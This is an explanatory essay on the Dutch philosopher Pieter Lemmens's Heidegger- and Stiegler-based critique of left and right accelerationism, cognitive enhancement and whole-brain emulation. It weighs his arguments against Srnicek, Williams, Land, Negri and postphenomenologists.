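# Pieter Lemmens's critique of accelerationism and transhumanism

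## The ideas Lemmens takes from Heidegger and Stiegler

Pieter Lemmens, a Dutch philosopher of technology who teaches at Radboud University in Nijmegen, criticizes both accelerationism and transhumanism. Accelerationists hold that the way to get beyond the present is to intensify capitalist or technological development, and transhumanists want to use technology to extend human capacities beyond their present limits. Lemmens thinks both misjudge what technology already does to the people who live with it, and he argues for changing technology's direction. He bases his argument on the work of the German philosopher Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) and the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020).

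Lemmens trained as a biologist with a special interest in human evolution, then became absorbed in Heidegger while studying philosophy. He found the two hard to reconcile, because Heidegger describes human existence as an openness to a world in which things have meaning, and Lemmens could not see how biological evolution would produce such a creature. In late 2005, while writing a dissertation on biotechnology, he came across the first volume of Stiegler's *Technics and Time* in the faculty library and found an answer in its claim that humans became human by making tools. He went on to hold a post-doctoral fellowship at Wageningen, according to PhilPeople, and to write many articles on Stiegler. Lemmens and Van Den Eede (2021), in *Rethinking Technology in the Anthropocene*, list human enhancement, Marxist theory and the planetary system of technology among his subjects. Much of this work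 explains Stiegler's ideas, and he wrote some of it with the philosopher Yuk Hui, so the claims in it are not always his own.

### Enframing, and what Stiegler changes in it

In the lecture later published as "The Question Concerning Technology", Heidegger argued that the essence of modern technology is not itself technological. His example is a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine, which people can build only if they already see the river as a source of water pressure. He called this way of seeing Enframing (*Gestell*). He thought Greek craft, by contrast, brought something forth. As Lemmens and Hui (2017) summarise the lecture in *Reframing the Technosphere*, every being appears under Enframing only as something to calculate and command, a "standing-reserve". People also become part of this reserve.

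Heidegger did not think that anyone had chosen this way of seeing, or that different machines would change it. In his view, engineers build machines in response to Enframing and never bring it about. He denied that it was a fate that compels, and he liked to quote Hölderlin's line that the saving power grows where the danger is. But by the saving power he meant a turning in how being shows itself to us, which no one can engineer.

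Stiegler accepts Heidegger's diagnosis but rejects his order of explanation. He argues that humans have no fixed nature and use tools to make up for the lack. He illustrates this with the Greek myth of Epimetheus, who gave all the natural gifts to the other animals and left none for humans, so his brother Prometheus stole fire for them. For scientific support, Stiegler draws on the paleoanthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan, who described human evolution as a long movement of functions out of the body and into things.

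Memory is central to Stiegler's account. A species carries one kind of memory in its genes, and an individual carries another in its nervous system. Humans also have a third kind, stored in tools, rituals and writing, which makes what one person learned available to later generations. Stiegler calls this epiphylogenetic memory, "a past that I never lived but that is nevertheless my past". He also applies this idea to the philosophy of time. Edmund Husserl had distinguished holding a note in mind while the next one sounds from recalling the melody a day later. Stiegler adds the recording and the score, which he calls tertiary retention, and argues that such external traces shape the other two.

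If that is right, there was never a non-technical way of being human to go back to. Lemmens and Hui conclude that Heidegger's turning has to become a change within our technical relation to things. Lemmens therefore doesn't simply want less technology.

The thesis is perhaps too strong. Lemmens concedes that it smacks of technological reductionism, since it makes language, images and social life all depend on technical supports. He replies that these supports condition human life without determining it, because societies take up the same technique in different ways. This answers the charge of determinism, but it does less to show that tools come before, say, human cooperation. For that claim he relies heavily on Leroi-Gourhan's account of prehistory.

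Stiegler calls every technology a *pharmakon*, the Greek word for a drug that is both poison and remedy. Writing is the classic example. Plato worried that it would weaken memory, yet philosophy has depended on it ever since. In *Social Autonomy and Heteronomy in the Age of ICT*, Lemmens reports Stiegler's view that digital networks are a change on the scale of writing and printing, and that they will change how people think as thoroughly.

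Stiegler proposes studying such changes through an organology, an analysis of how the organs of body and mind, technical organs (tools and machines) and social organizations evolve together. A new technical system first disrupts people and institutions, who then have to find a way of living with it. Whether the poison or the remedy prevails depends on how they adapt. "Toxic" therefore describes a whole arrangement of people, devices and institutions. Lemmens and Hui are still uneasy about the medical language. They ask what a healthy society would be and how its members could decide that democratically, but leave both questions open.

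### How knowledge passes into machines

Stiegler's diagnosis of the present arrangement centers on proletarianization. He takes the word from Marx but uses it to mean the loss of knowledge of how to make, live or think as that knowledge passes into machines and systems, so even a well-paid professional can be proletarianized. Lemmens and Hui describe the history of proletarianization as a series of attempts to push back the limits of capitalism, each of which used up something else.

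Marx held that profit comes from labour, but that competition drives firms to replace labour with machines. The rate of profit is *s*/(*c* + *v*), where *s* is surplus value, *c* is spending on machinery and materials, and *v* is wages. If *s*/*v* stays constant while *c* grows relative to *v*, the rate falls. Lemmens and Hui adopt this tendency from Marx without defending it and make it the first limit. Firms tried to counter it by automating their factories further, which transferred the artisan's skill to the machine and left the artisan to tend it.

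By the end of the nineteenth century, factories were producing more than they could sell. On this account, industry responded by using marketing, public relations and advertising to fit people's wants to its output. Stiegler often cites Edward Bernays, who brought psychoanalytic technique into the field. Consumers gradually gave up *savoir-vivre*, the knowledge of how to live, along with responsibility for their own way of life.

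This led to the second limit, which Stiegler calls a "tendential fall in libidinal energy". He draws on Freud to distinguish desire, an investment in something people can wait for and look after, from drive, which is close to addiction and aims at immediate satisfaction. Stiegler argues that a century of marketing has reduced desire to drive, so that by the end of the twentieth century the economy depended on compulsive consumption and short-term speculation. The phrase copies Marx's about the rate of profit, but the likeness is loose. One could at least try to compute Marx's rate, whereas Lemmens and Hui offer no measure of libidinal energy. They retell Stiegler's case of a jobless man who killed eight people in 2002 in order to feel that he existed, but one case is not enough to support a claim about a whole economy.

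Digital networks take the process further. Stiegler calls the capture and steering of attention "psychopower". It was already exercised through radio, cinema and television, but the Internet adds continuous calculation that anticipates what people will want before they have formed a wish. Stiegler (2018), in *Escaping the Anthropocene*, treats big data as the key example. Workers had already lost their skills, and consumerism had destroyed people's knowledge of how to live. He thinks people are now also losing the knowledge of how to think, and with it the capacity to form a judgment about either skills or ways of living.

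Lemmens and Hui identify the third limit with the Anthropocene, the proposed geological epoch in which humans have become a dominant force on the planet, and they present this identification as their own argument. They reason that people who have lost command of their attention cannot care for anything over a long period, including the Earth, so the climate crisis is a symptom of a crisis of the mind. They grant that carbon emissions have to come down. But a coal plant warms the atmosphere whether or not its customers can control their attention, so the argument needs a further premise, that societies will not manage to cut emissions until they have restored the capacity for care. This may be true, but Lemmens and Hui do not show it.

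### Entropy, in physics and in Stiegler

Around 2014 Stiegler began to restate all this in the vocabulary of thermodynamics. *The Thermodynamics of Life as a Speculative Model for Planetary Technology* (2024) defines entropy as a measure of disorder, randomness or the dissipation of useful energy. Boltzmann's formula makes this exact as *S* = *k* ln *W*, where *W* is the number of microscopic arrangements that would look the same from outside and *k* is a constant. Hot coffee cools because there are vastly more ways for its heat to spread through the room than to stay in the cup. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall. One part of the system can become more ordered if entropy rises at least as much in the rest, as when a refrigerator cools its inside and warms the kitchen.

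The physicist Erwin Schrödinger argued in 1944 that living things stay alive by keeping their own entropy low. This local reduction in entropy is called negentropy. The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen later applied the idea to economics. He argued that production turns low-entropy resources into high-entropy waste, using what he called exosomatic instruments, which are organs outside the body. This idea of tools closely matches Stiegler's. But Lemmens and Hui also report Georgescu-Roegen's conclusion that the economic process is always entropic. Read as physics, that conclusion conflicts with Stiegler's hope for a negentropic economy, which they report a few lines later.

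Stiegler's hope makes sense only because he uses these terms more broadly than physicists do. For him, entropy also means the loss of diversity, knowledge and possibility in minds and institutions. A profession becomes more entropic in this sense when its members follow software prompts instead of judging cases themselves, even if wind power runs the computers. Because technology is a pharmakon, it can increase or reduce this entropy. Stiegler renames the Anthropocene the "Entropocene" because, he argues, the automation of knowledge produces entropy on a massive scale. However, the link between lost know-how and waste heat rests on an argument about how societies behave, not on an equation.

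With these terms Stiegler rewrites Enframing. Lemmens (2021), in *Thermodynamics of the Technosphere*, says that he replaces an ontological conception with an organological one. Enframing, which had been a way in which things show up, becomes the technosphere, the planet-wide system of human technology, whose workings have a thermodynamic side that Heidegger never considered. Stiegler's *The Ordeal of Truth* (2021) rereads Heidegger's danger and turning along the same lines. The turning becomes a bifurcation, a change of direction that the existing trend makes improbable. Stiegler explains human agency in this bifurcation through Gilles Deleuze's notion of quasi-causality, in which people take up a condition they did not choose and make it the start of something else.

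Lemmens accepts most of this and wants to place it in a broader context. He draws on Earth System Science, which studies the planet's air, water, rock and life as one coupled system. He also uses the gradient theory of Eric Schneider and Dorion Sagan, who argue that organized structures arise and persist because they even out differences in temperature, pressure or chemical concentration. He takes the phrase "thermodynamic imperative" from Jeffrey Wicken to describe the planetary drive behind the process.

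Lemmens suggests that this may benefit Stiegler's account, but it looks more like a problem for that account. Stiegler treats order and entropy as opposed, whereas in gradient theory order appears because it helps energy dissipate. If that holds for the technosphere, we should expect complex technology to come with rising entropy production, which makes it harder to imagine a technology that counters entropy.

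### Technology with a capital T

Lemmens can reject a general speeding-up of technology only if he can speak of technology in general. Many philosophers of technology have thought that a mistake since the 1990s. Their "empirical turn" moved attention from technology as such to particular artefacts in particular settings. The American philosopher Don Ihde led this turn with postphenomenology, the study of how specific devices shape perception and action, and the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek developed it further. Both reject talk of "Technology with a capital T", a single force with its own logic.

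Ihde (2022), in *Postphenomenology, the Empirical Turn and "Transcendentality"*, rests the case on the belief that particular technologies differ from one another. He argues elsewhere that Heidegger modelled his picture of technology on giant industrial machinery, and that this picture fits nanoscale work badly. The same artefact can also be different things in different places; Ihde's example is the sardine can that people in New Guinea wore as headgear. Verbeek criticises Lemmens directly in *The Struggle for Technology*, where he calls for an approach "from within" and places Stiegler in a Marxist tradition of thinking in terms of struggle. In *Love and Realism*, Lemmens (2017) understands the charge to be that he disregards "actual technologies" and applies ready-made frameworks from outside.

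Lemmens admits that a fully deterministic view of technology is hard to defend, and he does not object to the study of artefacts. But he thinks the empirical turn has mistaken variety at one level for the absence of any tendency at another. Lemmens and Van Den Eede list four grounds for seeing a partly independent dynamic in technology. The first is that, historically, technical systems hit internal limits, transform themselves and force the rest of society to readjust. Second, Leroi-Gourhan found technical tendencies that cut across cultures. Third, the philosopher Gilbert Simondon showed that industrial machines evolve towards tighter integration of their parts, with the engineer mostly helping along what the design already made possible. The fourth is Stiegler's own account of how functions move out of the body and unsettle societies in the process.

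Lemmens finds the sardine can example trivial. He asks whether the Internet, or a phone running one of the two available operating systems, really becomes a different thing in each culture, and answers that such systems are making cultures more alike. This is the weaker part of his reply. Having only two operating systems shows that supply is concentrated, but people can still do very different things with them. Establishing whether uses are converging would take the kind of research he finds too narrow, yet he treats convergence as undeniable without giving figures.

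Lemmens's argument from scale is stronger. Boilers and server farms change the climate only in aggregate, so a method that looks only at one device in one setting will miss the effect. Lemmens (2020), in *From Geocide to Geocare*, complains that this is why his field has hardly noticed the technosphere. This is a good argument for studying technology as a whole. It does not yet show that the whole has a single character, as his critique of the accelerationists requires, because many unlike things can add up to one large effect.

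## Why Lemmens rejects left and right accelerationism

Accelerationists disagree about whether technology has a single character. The British philosopher Nick Land thinks it does, because he regards technological development and capitalism as one process. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, who write from a loosely Marxist position, think the two can be separated. Lemmens has argued in print against Srnicek and Williams, but readers have to infer his objection to Land from the rest of his philosophy.

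### What the accelerationists want

According to *A Marxist heresy?*, the critic Benjamin Noys coined the name "accelerationism" in a 2010 book as a criticism, but Land was happy to use it. Land explains his position in "A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism", an essay that also appeared on the blog Obsolete Capitalism (2017). He starts from cybernetics, the study of feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback to keep the temperature near one value by cutting the heating when a room gets too warm. With positive feedback, a change causes more of the same change. Land thinks commerce and industry stimulate each other in this way, and that the process intensifies as it continues. On this view, the process has no purpose beyond its own growth, and mankind is "its temporary host, not its master".

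Land doesn't believe anyone could take control of this. Deliberation takes time, and he thinks the process keeps shortening the time available, so institutions always act too late. He doesn't want control either. He draws on *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), where Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari ask whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or push further into it. Marx had said in 1848 that he favoured free trade because it would hasten the social revolution. But Marx expected the revolution to end capitalism, whereas Land sees no difference between destroying capitalism and intensifying it.

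Srnicek and Williams published their alternative on the website Critical Legal Thinking, as *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013). They accuse Land of confusing speed with acceleration. They say capitalism moves fast but only in profitable directions, which is why it produces patent wars and slightly better gadgets. They want the left to take over the existing systems of production, finance and logistics and use them for common ends. They deny being techno-utopians, since they think technology is necessary for this but never sufficient without political action.

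Land replies that Srnicek and Williams have drawn an artificial line between capitalism and technological acceleration. He says that anything that keeps acceleration going will by its essence be capital. This makes his claim true by definition, but leaves open whether an economy under public ownership could innovate quickly, which is what Srnicek and Williams need to know.

Srnicek and Williams (2015) also criticize their own side, the left. In *Inventing the Future*, they call its preference for the local, the spontaneous and the small "folk politics". They retell an activist's memory of a summit in 2001, where protesters pulled down the fence around the conference centre and then mostly stood on it, because they had no plan for getting through. British campaigners have saved particular hospitals, but the wider privatization of the health service has continued. Srnicek and Williams conclude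 that such local victories don't add up to a change in the system.

Their own programme has four demands: full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income and a weaker work ethic. Automation reduces the demand for labour, and a three-day weekend should give workers more bargaining power by reducing the supply. The basic income lets people enjoy the time they gain, if it is enough to live on, goes to everyone and supplements the welfare state. In *Towards a Post-Work World*, Srnicek (2017) restated the fourth demand as "an ethic of play".

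### The objections in "Apocalypse, Now!"

In a few sharp paragraphs of *Apocalypse, Now! Peter Sloterdijk and Bernard Stiegler on the Anthropocene* (2017), Lemmens and Hui say that this programme rests on a "rather simple if not naïve understanding of technology". They add that, apart from its weaker work ethic, it matches the agenda of the Chinese Communist Party. This comparison doesn't help much, because they name no Chinese policy and it is hard to think of one that would match an unconditional basic income.

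They also defend direct action. They write that it is still open to debate whether earlier forms of resistance were futile, and that there is something cynical about intellectuals who declare them futile while sitting at a computer. They find it grotesque to answer the failure of protest with a plan to appropriate Facebook or Google. In their view, resistance to global capitalism depends on locality, which people can achieve only through personal contacts and concrete projects. They take this emphasis on locality from Stiegler and the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk.

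Yet they concede that the Anthropocene is a problem of scale of the highest order, and that the small-scale politics of the anti-globalization movement no longer works against it. They distrust national governments, which they describe as pawns of the financial markets, but they point out that European governments acted on a global scale when they rescued the banks in 2008. Apart from multinational companies, they say, only states can mobilize resources for large projects. Their own proposal, an alliance they call an "internation", would also extend well beyond the local, beginning with scholars and universities around the world.

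So on the question of scale, Lemmens and Hui are closer to the accelerationists than their tone suggests. Srnicek and Williams say direct action is insufficient, but they don't call it useless, and they count the hospital campaigns as real successes. The essay gives little argument for its remaining charge, naivety about technology. Lemmens argues for it more fully in a solo article from the same year on digital networks and social autonomy.

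### The dispute over the general intellect

Lemmens directs that article at the Italian post-autonomists, a group of Marxists who study how changes in technology alter the struggle between workers and capital. The best known is Antonio Negri, who wrote several books with the American theorist Michael Hardt. Lemmens and the post-autonomists disagree about the "general intellect," a phrase Marx used once in the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of the 1850s, to mean the scientific knowledge that industry builds into machinery. Factory workers encounter this knowledge as something alien, and their employer owns it.

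Negri reverses this idea, arguing that when people work by writing code, solving problems or dealing with customers, the crucial knowledge is in their own heads. They carry their means of production with them again, which makes them less dependent on capital. Hardt and Negri add that digital networks allow such workers to cooperate on their own initiative, and they see this cooperation as a model for a thoroughgoing democracy.

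Following Stiegler, Lemmens argues that networks are taking over mental functions that workers used to perform themselves. He concludes that the general intellect is undergoing proletarianization, whereas Negri believes it is escaping it. Lemmens finds support in Franco Berardi, a post-autonomist with a much darker view. Berardi observes that online information grows virtually without limit while the time a mind has to process it stays finite. He blames this mismatch for anxiety, depression and a scattering of attention that stops people from forming bonds of solidarity.

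But Berardi at one point recommends "radical passivity", which Lemmens can't accept. Lemmens replies that any politics today has to take place on the networks themselves, because they are also the remedy. A television viewer can only receive, whereas someone on a network can also send, annotate and classify. Lemmens follows Stiegler in treating free software and Wikipedia as first signs of what people could do with these features.

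Lemmens also disagrees with Stiegler here. He finds it more than a bit naive to expect governments to lead such a change while they side with capital against workers. He says the initiative has to come from below, and realistically from the "least proletarianized" part of the workforce. This is hard to reconcile with his and Hui's appeal to the state.

Kate Milberry, a critical theorist of technology and one of two commentators on the article, thinks the concept of the pharmakon is inadequate for diagnosing workers' problems. She argues that capitalist relations are built into the technology, so people have to change those relations before they can change the technical basis of their lives, and that they can do so only through an ethic of care, or love. Lemmens calls this idealist. He replies that if digital networks wear down people's capacity for affection, one should ask what produces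 and destroys that capacity before preaching love. His reply is fair, but it also raises a problem for him, because the people who are to redesign the networks have lost some of the abilities they would need to do it. He relies on the "least proletarianized" workers to solve this problem, but they look rather like a vanguard, which a movement from below was supposed to do without.

Verbeek's comment, *The Struggle for Technology*, raises a political objection as well as the methodological one. He thinks Lemmens leaves only two options, enslavement or reconquest, and treats information technology as a mere vehicle of capitalism. Verbeek points to the protests in Iran, Egypt and Tunisia, where social media opened political space, though he warns against overrating the role of social media. Lemmens answers that he never saw networks as purely oppressive. He wants to fight capitalism with the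 technologies it produced, and he doesn't expect a final liberation, because technology is a pharmakon that never stops being poisonous and people have to keep treating it.

In the same reply he cites the political theorist Jodi Dean, who took part in Occupy and credits its success more to people gathering outdoors than to social media. Her account fits the defence of direct action in the essay Lemmens wrote with Hui. Lemmens maintains that the networks' power to proletarianize far outweighs their power to liberate, and he refers to a growing empirical literature by writers such as Nicholas Carr and Eli Pariser. That comparison requires some way to weigh lost knowledge against new forms of cooperation, and he doesn't provide one.

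### From networks to platforms

The article doesn't discuss accelerationism, so applying it to Srnicek and Williams is a reconstruction. The connection is plausible because Negri published reflections on their manifesto in 2014, according to Monoskop's bibliography, and *Critique of Accelerationism* compares them with Berardi, who thinks acceleration only strengthens capital.

Negri and the accelerationists Srnicek and Williams all assume that capitalism has already produced most of what a freer society would need, and that the task is to claim it. Negri finds these resources in workers' minds, while Srnicek and Williams find them in the platforms. Lemmens objected to Negri that the technology has meanwhile changed the people who are supposed to claim them. Suppose a city takes over a delivery company, so that the profits go to the public and the couriers earn more. If the app still picks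 every job and route, the couriers learn no more about organizing deliveries than before, and remain just as proletarianized.

The difference is clearest in the case of full automation. Srnicek and Williams don't assume it will happen by itself, because companies put off buying machines while labour is cheap. They therefore propose higher minimum wages, more state investment and research into technologies that "replace rather than augment workers". They cite estimates that machines could do between 47 and 80 per cent of existing jobs, which they treat as the outer limit of a political project rather than a forecast.

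If software took over all of an accountant's work, Srnicek and Williams would say that she gains time and keeps an income. On Stiegler's account, which Lemmens adopts, she would also stop exercising her judgment, and after a generation few people might be able to tell when the software had made a mistake. She might well spend her free time on networks that companies designed to hold her attention. Srnicek and Williams propose a basic income and a three-day weekend, which address neither problem. They also prefer machines that replace workers to machines that augment them, so they reject the sort of technology that could build her skill.

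The media theorist Alexander Galloway raises a similar worry in *Brometheanism* without relying on Lemmens. He says automation reduces work for some people but changes it for everyone, removing skill from some jobs and creating specialist jobs in designing and repairing the machines. He uses Stiegler's reading of the Epimetheus myth to criticize modern admirers of Prometheus, who he says forget both the original mistake and the ending, in which Hermes gives a sense of justice to everyone alike. Galloway also objects that Srnicek and Williams never examine the machines on which their future depends. Verbeek makes a similar criticism of Lemmens.

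Accelerationists can fairly reply that moving goods wrecked workers' bodies before logistics was automated, and that few people would bring that work back for the sake of the knowledge it required. A shorter working week would also give people time to practise skills that no employer pays for. To answer this, Lemmens has to say which kinds of lost knowledge matter, and the concept of proletarianization doesn't provide a way to decide.

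### How much disagreement is left

The charge of naivety fits the manifesto better than *Inventing the Future*, in which Srnicek and Williams devote several pages to the limits of repurposing. They note that the Soviet Union adopted capitalist machinery and management wholesale, and its workers became cogs again. Numerical control, the automatic guidance of machine tools, can set the pace of work and make a manager's power look like a mechanical necessity.

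They therefore propose a test. A technology has no place after capitalism if its only role is to exploit workers, or if it cannot function without exploiting them. Taylorism, the management of work through close control of each task, fails this test, and so do nuclear weapons, because they require the capacity for mass destruction. They say that most technologies are ambiguous and that the task is to shift the balance. For example, a machine that makes skilled labour unnecessary gives managers more power but also makes jobs easier to share. This comes very close to calling technology a pharmakon. Lemmens and Hui cite the page that lists the four demands but don't discuss these later pages.

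The book's best example even supports Lemmens's position. In the 1970s, workers at Lucas, a British maker of military equipment, asked one another and their communities what else they could make with their skills and machines. They drew up a plan of more than 1,200 pages proposing 150 products, including medical devices and heating for social housing. Management resisted and the plan fell short of its goals, although it slowed the loss of jobs. The workers used their knowledge to redirect a technology, which is what Lemmens means by deproletarianization.

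Some disagreement remains. Srnicek and Williams ask whether a technology has to exploit or dominate people, while Lemmens would also ask what abilities its users lose. A public video service without advertising could pass their test and still keep people watching for hours. But the disagreement is narrower than the word "naïve" implies, and most of it is about full automation. If Srnicek and Williams dropped their preference for replacing workers, their view of technology would be hard to distinguish from his.

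### Land and effective accelerationism

"Apocalypse, Now!" does not mention Land, and neither do the titles and summaries of Lemmens's work on PhilPeople. But Lemmens's framework implies both agreement and disagreement with him. Land says that events now move faster than people's capacity to decide. Lemmens and Hui, reporting Stiegler, similarly say that society has almost no chance to adopt new technologies with care and can only adapt to them blindly. But they trace this to neoliberal governments' political choice to hand innovation over to the market. If they are right, politics could in principle undo it, whereas Land treats this lack of time as part of acceleration itself.

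The framework also implies that Land's account of the feedback loop is incomplete. Positive feedback needs something to feed it, and Stiegler's history of proletarianization describes what capitalism has used up so far, including skill, desire and attention. If new inventions depend on these, acceleration undermines itself. Land could reply that machines will eventually supply whatever people no longer can, since humans were only ever a temporary host. Facts can't settle the disagreement at that point, because Lemmens thinks the loss of human knowledge and care would be a catastrophe and has no argument that would persuade someone who doesn't mind it.

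Left accelerationism has largely faded since then. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) thinks it failed to last partly because it engaged too little with technology. He says it was right to question the left's fear of machines, but its enthusiasm for them was mostly the same attitude in reverse. This supports Lemmens and Hui's verdict, though Noys is not a Heideggerian and suggests that Heidegger may have been wrong about technology too.

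The right-wing form has lasted better. Noys mentions far-right attackers who use "accelerationism" to mean violence intended to escalate social conflict, and effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which emerged in the technology industry in 2022. Supporters of e/acc borrow from Land and want to develop artificial intelligence without regulation. Unlike Land, they give acceleration a goal, which is to spread consciousness, or whatever succeeds it, through the universe. Lemmens's argument against Negri would apply to them because they too expect the growth of technology to enlarge the mind, without asking what people lose to it.

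## Why Lemmens rejects transhumanist and superintelligent futures

Transhumanists hope to enhance the mind more directly, with drugs, implants and perhaps one day copies of the brain that run on computers. Lemmens has written one text on the modest end of this programme and one on the extreme end. Neither attacks transhumanism as a whole, so part of the case against it has to come from his writing on Heidegger and Stiegler.

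### Enhancement and the unfinished human

Lemmens (2015) complains in the abstract of *Cognitive Enhancement and Anthropotechnological Change* that debates about cognitive enhancement consistently disregard how closely humans and technology intertwine. They tend to start from a person with a given memory and power of concentration, then ask whether that person may improve them with a drug or device. Lemmens follows Stiegler in thinking that no such person ever existed apart from tools. People got their habits of memory and attention partly from writing and schooling, and new devices will change those habits again.

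This makes enhancement harder to judge than it looks. Suppose a drug lets a student concentrate for ten hours on any task. That is an improvement by her present standards. But if after some years her mind never wanders and she doesn't miss the wandering, her standards have changed too. Comparing her exam results before and after then won't settle whether she is better off.

The same point counts against many opponents of enhancement, although Lemmens's abstract names neither camp. Francis Fukuyama, for example, wants to protect a human nature that biotechnology might damage. If humans became human by using technology, there is no human nature untouched by technology to protect. Lemmens had already addressed this question in a 2006 Dutch article, listed on PhilPeople, about a lecture by Peter Sloterdijk that caused an uproar in Germany. Sloterdijk had described humanism as a way for people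 to tame themselves with books, which would mean that books already shape human nature, and speculated that genetic engineering might one day replace books in this role.

In a draft paper from about 2015, *Philosophy of technology in the age of the anthropocene*, Lemmens says that technology gave human life a freedom and openness that take it beyond mere survival. This freedom and openness is what he most wants to defend, so he can't be objecting that enhancement is unnatural. A careful conservative could still give up the idea of a fixed nature and defend something more specific, such as the element of chance in who is born, and Lemmens's history of tools doesn't rebut that position.

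Lemmens reaches a moderate conclusion about enhancement. He offers guidelines for a "positive pharmacology" of enhancement technologies and suggests treating them as what Michel Foucault called technologies of the self, practices by which people deliberately work on themselves, such as keeping a diary. But he worries that enhancement may add to proletarianization because it is arriving under cognitive capitalism, an economy that profits from mental work.

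### People as material to optimize

Heidegger's idea of Enframing supports a more general suspicion that a project to optimize memory, mood and lifespan treats human beings as stock, so that they become the material as well as the engineers.

In the draft, Lemmens describes the underlying danger that people come to relate to things only by calculating and lose the ability to question this. In the case of enhancement, someone would keep asking how to raise a score and stop asking whether it measured anything worth having. This application is a reconstruction, because the draft deals with the Anthropocene. J. I. Bailey's 2014 article *Enframing the Flesh*, which Lemmens and a co-author later cited, makes the argument about transhumanism explicitly.

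Heidegger wrote of a hidden law of the Earth that gives each being its own circle of possibilities, and he thought Enframing forces things beyond that circle. One could read this as a defense of natural limits. But Lemmens doubts that people could learn much about this law through quiet receptiveness, and he points out that Earth System Science, itself a product of technology, has shown how vulnerable the planet is.

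He also changes Heidegger's idea of the danger. Heidegger located it in the way being shows itself, separate from any harm that particular machines do. Lemmens replies that actual devices help shape how people see things, and that a device can open questions as well as close them. That seems right, but it weakens the objection to transhumanism. If some devices open questions, nobody can know in advance that a memory implant will close them. Schools, hospitals and sports coaches also measure people and try to improve them, so the objection applies only where optimizing has replaced every other way of relating to a person, which would be hard to show of a whole movement.

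### Adapting and adopting

Stiegler distinguishes adapting to a technology from adopting it. People adapt when they adjust to whatever has arrived. They adopt a technology when they work out together what to do with it, changing both the technology and their institutions. Lemmens and Hui report that Stiegler expects this work to happen in politics, law, education and the skilled professions, which get little chance to do it while the market drives innovation.

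Suppose a company sells a stimulant to office workers. A few take it and finish early, so their manager shortens the deadlines, and soon the others need it to keep up. Each worker made a choice, but nobody decided the office should run this way. Adoption would mean that the staff and their doctors first discussed what the drug was for. They might allow it on night shifts and forbid managers from assuming its use when they plan work.

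The texts support this objection to transhumanism only in part. Lemmens's enhancement article makes the link to cognitive capitalism. In "Apocalypse, Now!", he and Hui remark in passing that excitement about technology can make it look as if a brighter transhumanist future is coming. They report that Stiegler uses "denial" to describe scholars too easily satisfied with digital technology to take a fierce critique seriously. In a later dialogue, *Landscapes of Technological Thoughts* (2021), Lemmens extends the complaint to his own discipline. He thinks its recent turn to ethics partly reflects its alignment with "exclusively profit-driven technological innovation".

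This objection is about who controls enhancement, not about its goal. If a public health service offered a treatment for ageing after a long and open debate, people would be adopting it in Stiegler's sense, and a transhumanist could welcome that.

### Uploading and the fear of death

In *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety* (2016), Linssen and Lemmens ask whether whole-brain emulation would free people from the fear of death. Charl Linssen, the first author, was at the Donders Institute, a brain research centre in Nijmegen. In whole-brain emulation, technicians would scan a brain, probably slicing it up in the process, and run a model of it on a computer. Linssen and Lemmens assume that this works and that the copy has the same identity and experience as the original.

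They argue that an uploaded mind would still need a body. Much of the brain deals with sensing and moving, and those areas are too entangled with the ones involved in planning and judgment to be removed without losing the ability to think. Abstract language also draws on bodily experience, as when people say that prices are going up. The new body could be a robot or a simulation, and people would probably get used to it quickly. When someone steers a robot while watching through its camera and an experimenter holds the robot over a cliff, the person's skin response matches the response to a real threat.

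Losing such a body would not kill anyone, because the computer could be somewhere safe. Backups would also make death a matter of degree, since a person restored from last year's copy would lose only a year. But the data could still disappear, and someone else might own the machines. Linssen and Lemmens quote the anthropologist Ernest Becker, who thought a fatal accident would be more threatening if it took 900 years from a person instead of 90. They expect people to get used to any level of safety and then demand more.

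The new body would also bring frustrations. Linssen and Lemmens think that part of today's fear of death comes from the body's limits, and even a customized body would have limits. They also describe a virtual-reality study in which researchers promised to store participants' avatars for future generations. When the participants learned that the promise was false, they got so angry that the researchers stopped the study.

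Linssen and Lemmens make a good case that uploading would not abolish the fear of death. They don't show that the fear would be as strong as it is now, and the angry participants had lost a promised memorial, which is much less serious than losing a life. Linssen and Lemmens write that "the possibility of the impossibility of continued existence" would always remain. The phrase closely echoes Heidegger's account of death in *Being and Time*, but they make no argument about Enframing. They mention the view that a human life needs an end to be authentic, and reply that uploading wouldn't remove the awareness of death anyway. They even suggest that redesigning one's body could be very fulfilling.

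Stiegler's theory of memory suggests a further objection, which Linssen and Lemmens don't raise. If part of human memory is in tools and writing, a scan of the brain will miss it. But an uploaded person could still read and use tools, so the objection would show only that uploads need a world of things as well as a body.

### Why object to the next step?

Transhumanists can use Lemmens's starting point against him. If humans have always been technical, it seems arbitrary to welcome writing but refuse a memory implant. Andy Clark's *Natural-Born Cyborgs*, which Lemmens cites in the enhancement article, makes this premise attractive by arguing that human minds are built to merge with tools. The premise also prevents Lemmens from replying, as Fukuyama can, that an implant violates human nature.

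Lemmens can say that a long history of tools doesn't make every new tool a good one. Stiegler adds that the lack people try to fill with technology grows with each attempt. A person who relies on a phone to find the way also needs a charger, a network and a company that maintains the maps. If Stiegler is right, there will never be a finished post-human who needs nothing. That is a reason to distrust promises of final liberation, but it applies equally to writing, so it isn't a specific objection to the implant.

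Lemmens does think the new technologies differ in one way: they are "interiorizing". He expects this to reshape the whole arrangement of bodies, tools and institutions. In the draft paper, he says people usually make something outside the body first and then take it in by learning skills and practices. A child, for example, needs years to learn to write. One could argue from this that a pill or an implant skips the learning, so people perform better without knowing more.

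This is the most promising answer available to him, but his paper with Linssen makes it harder to defend. They say that nobody can expect to simply "plug in" a skill, because the brain is so interconnected, and that new ways of perceiving and acting take practice. If so, implants will also require learning, and they will differ less from writing. Lemmens would then have to examine what users learn from each device, which is close to what his critics in the empirical turn wanted.

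### Superintelligence and the improbable

Lemmens has said much less about superintelligence. The enhancement article cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but the titles and abstracts on PhilPeople mention neither artificial intelligence nor the singularity, the point at which self-improving machines would exceed human understanding. The abstract of his dialogue with Hui discusses genomics and synthetic biology instead. In August 2024 he gave the annual Stiegler memorial lecture, which *Technophany* announced as a reading of Stiegler "after the Covid Event".

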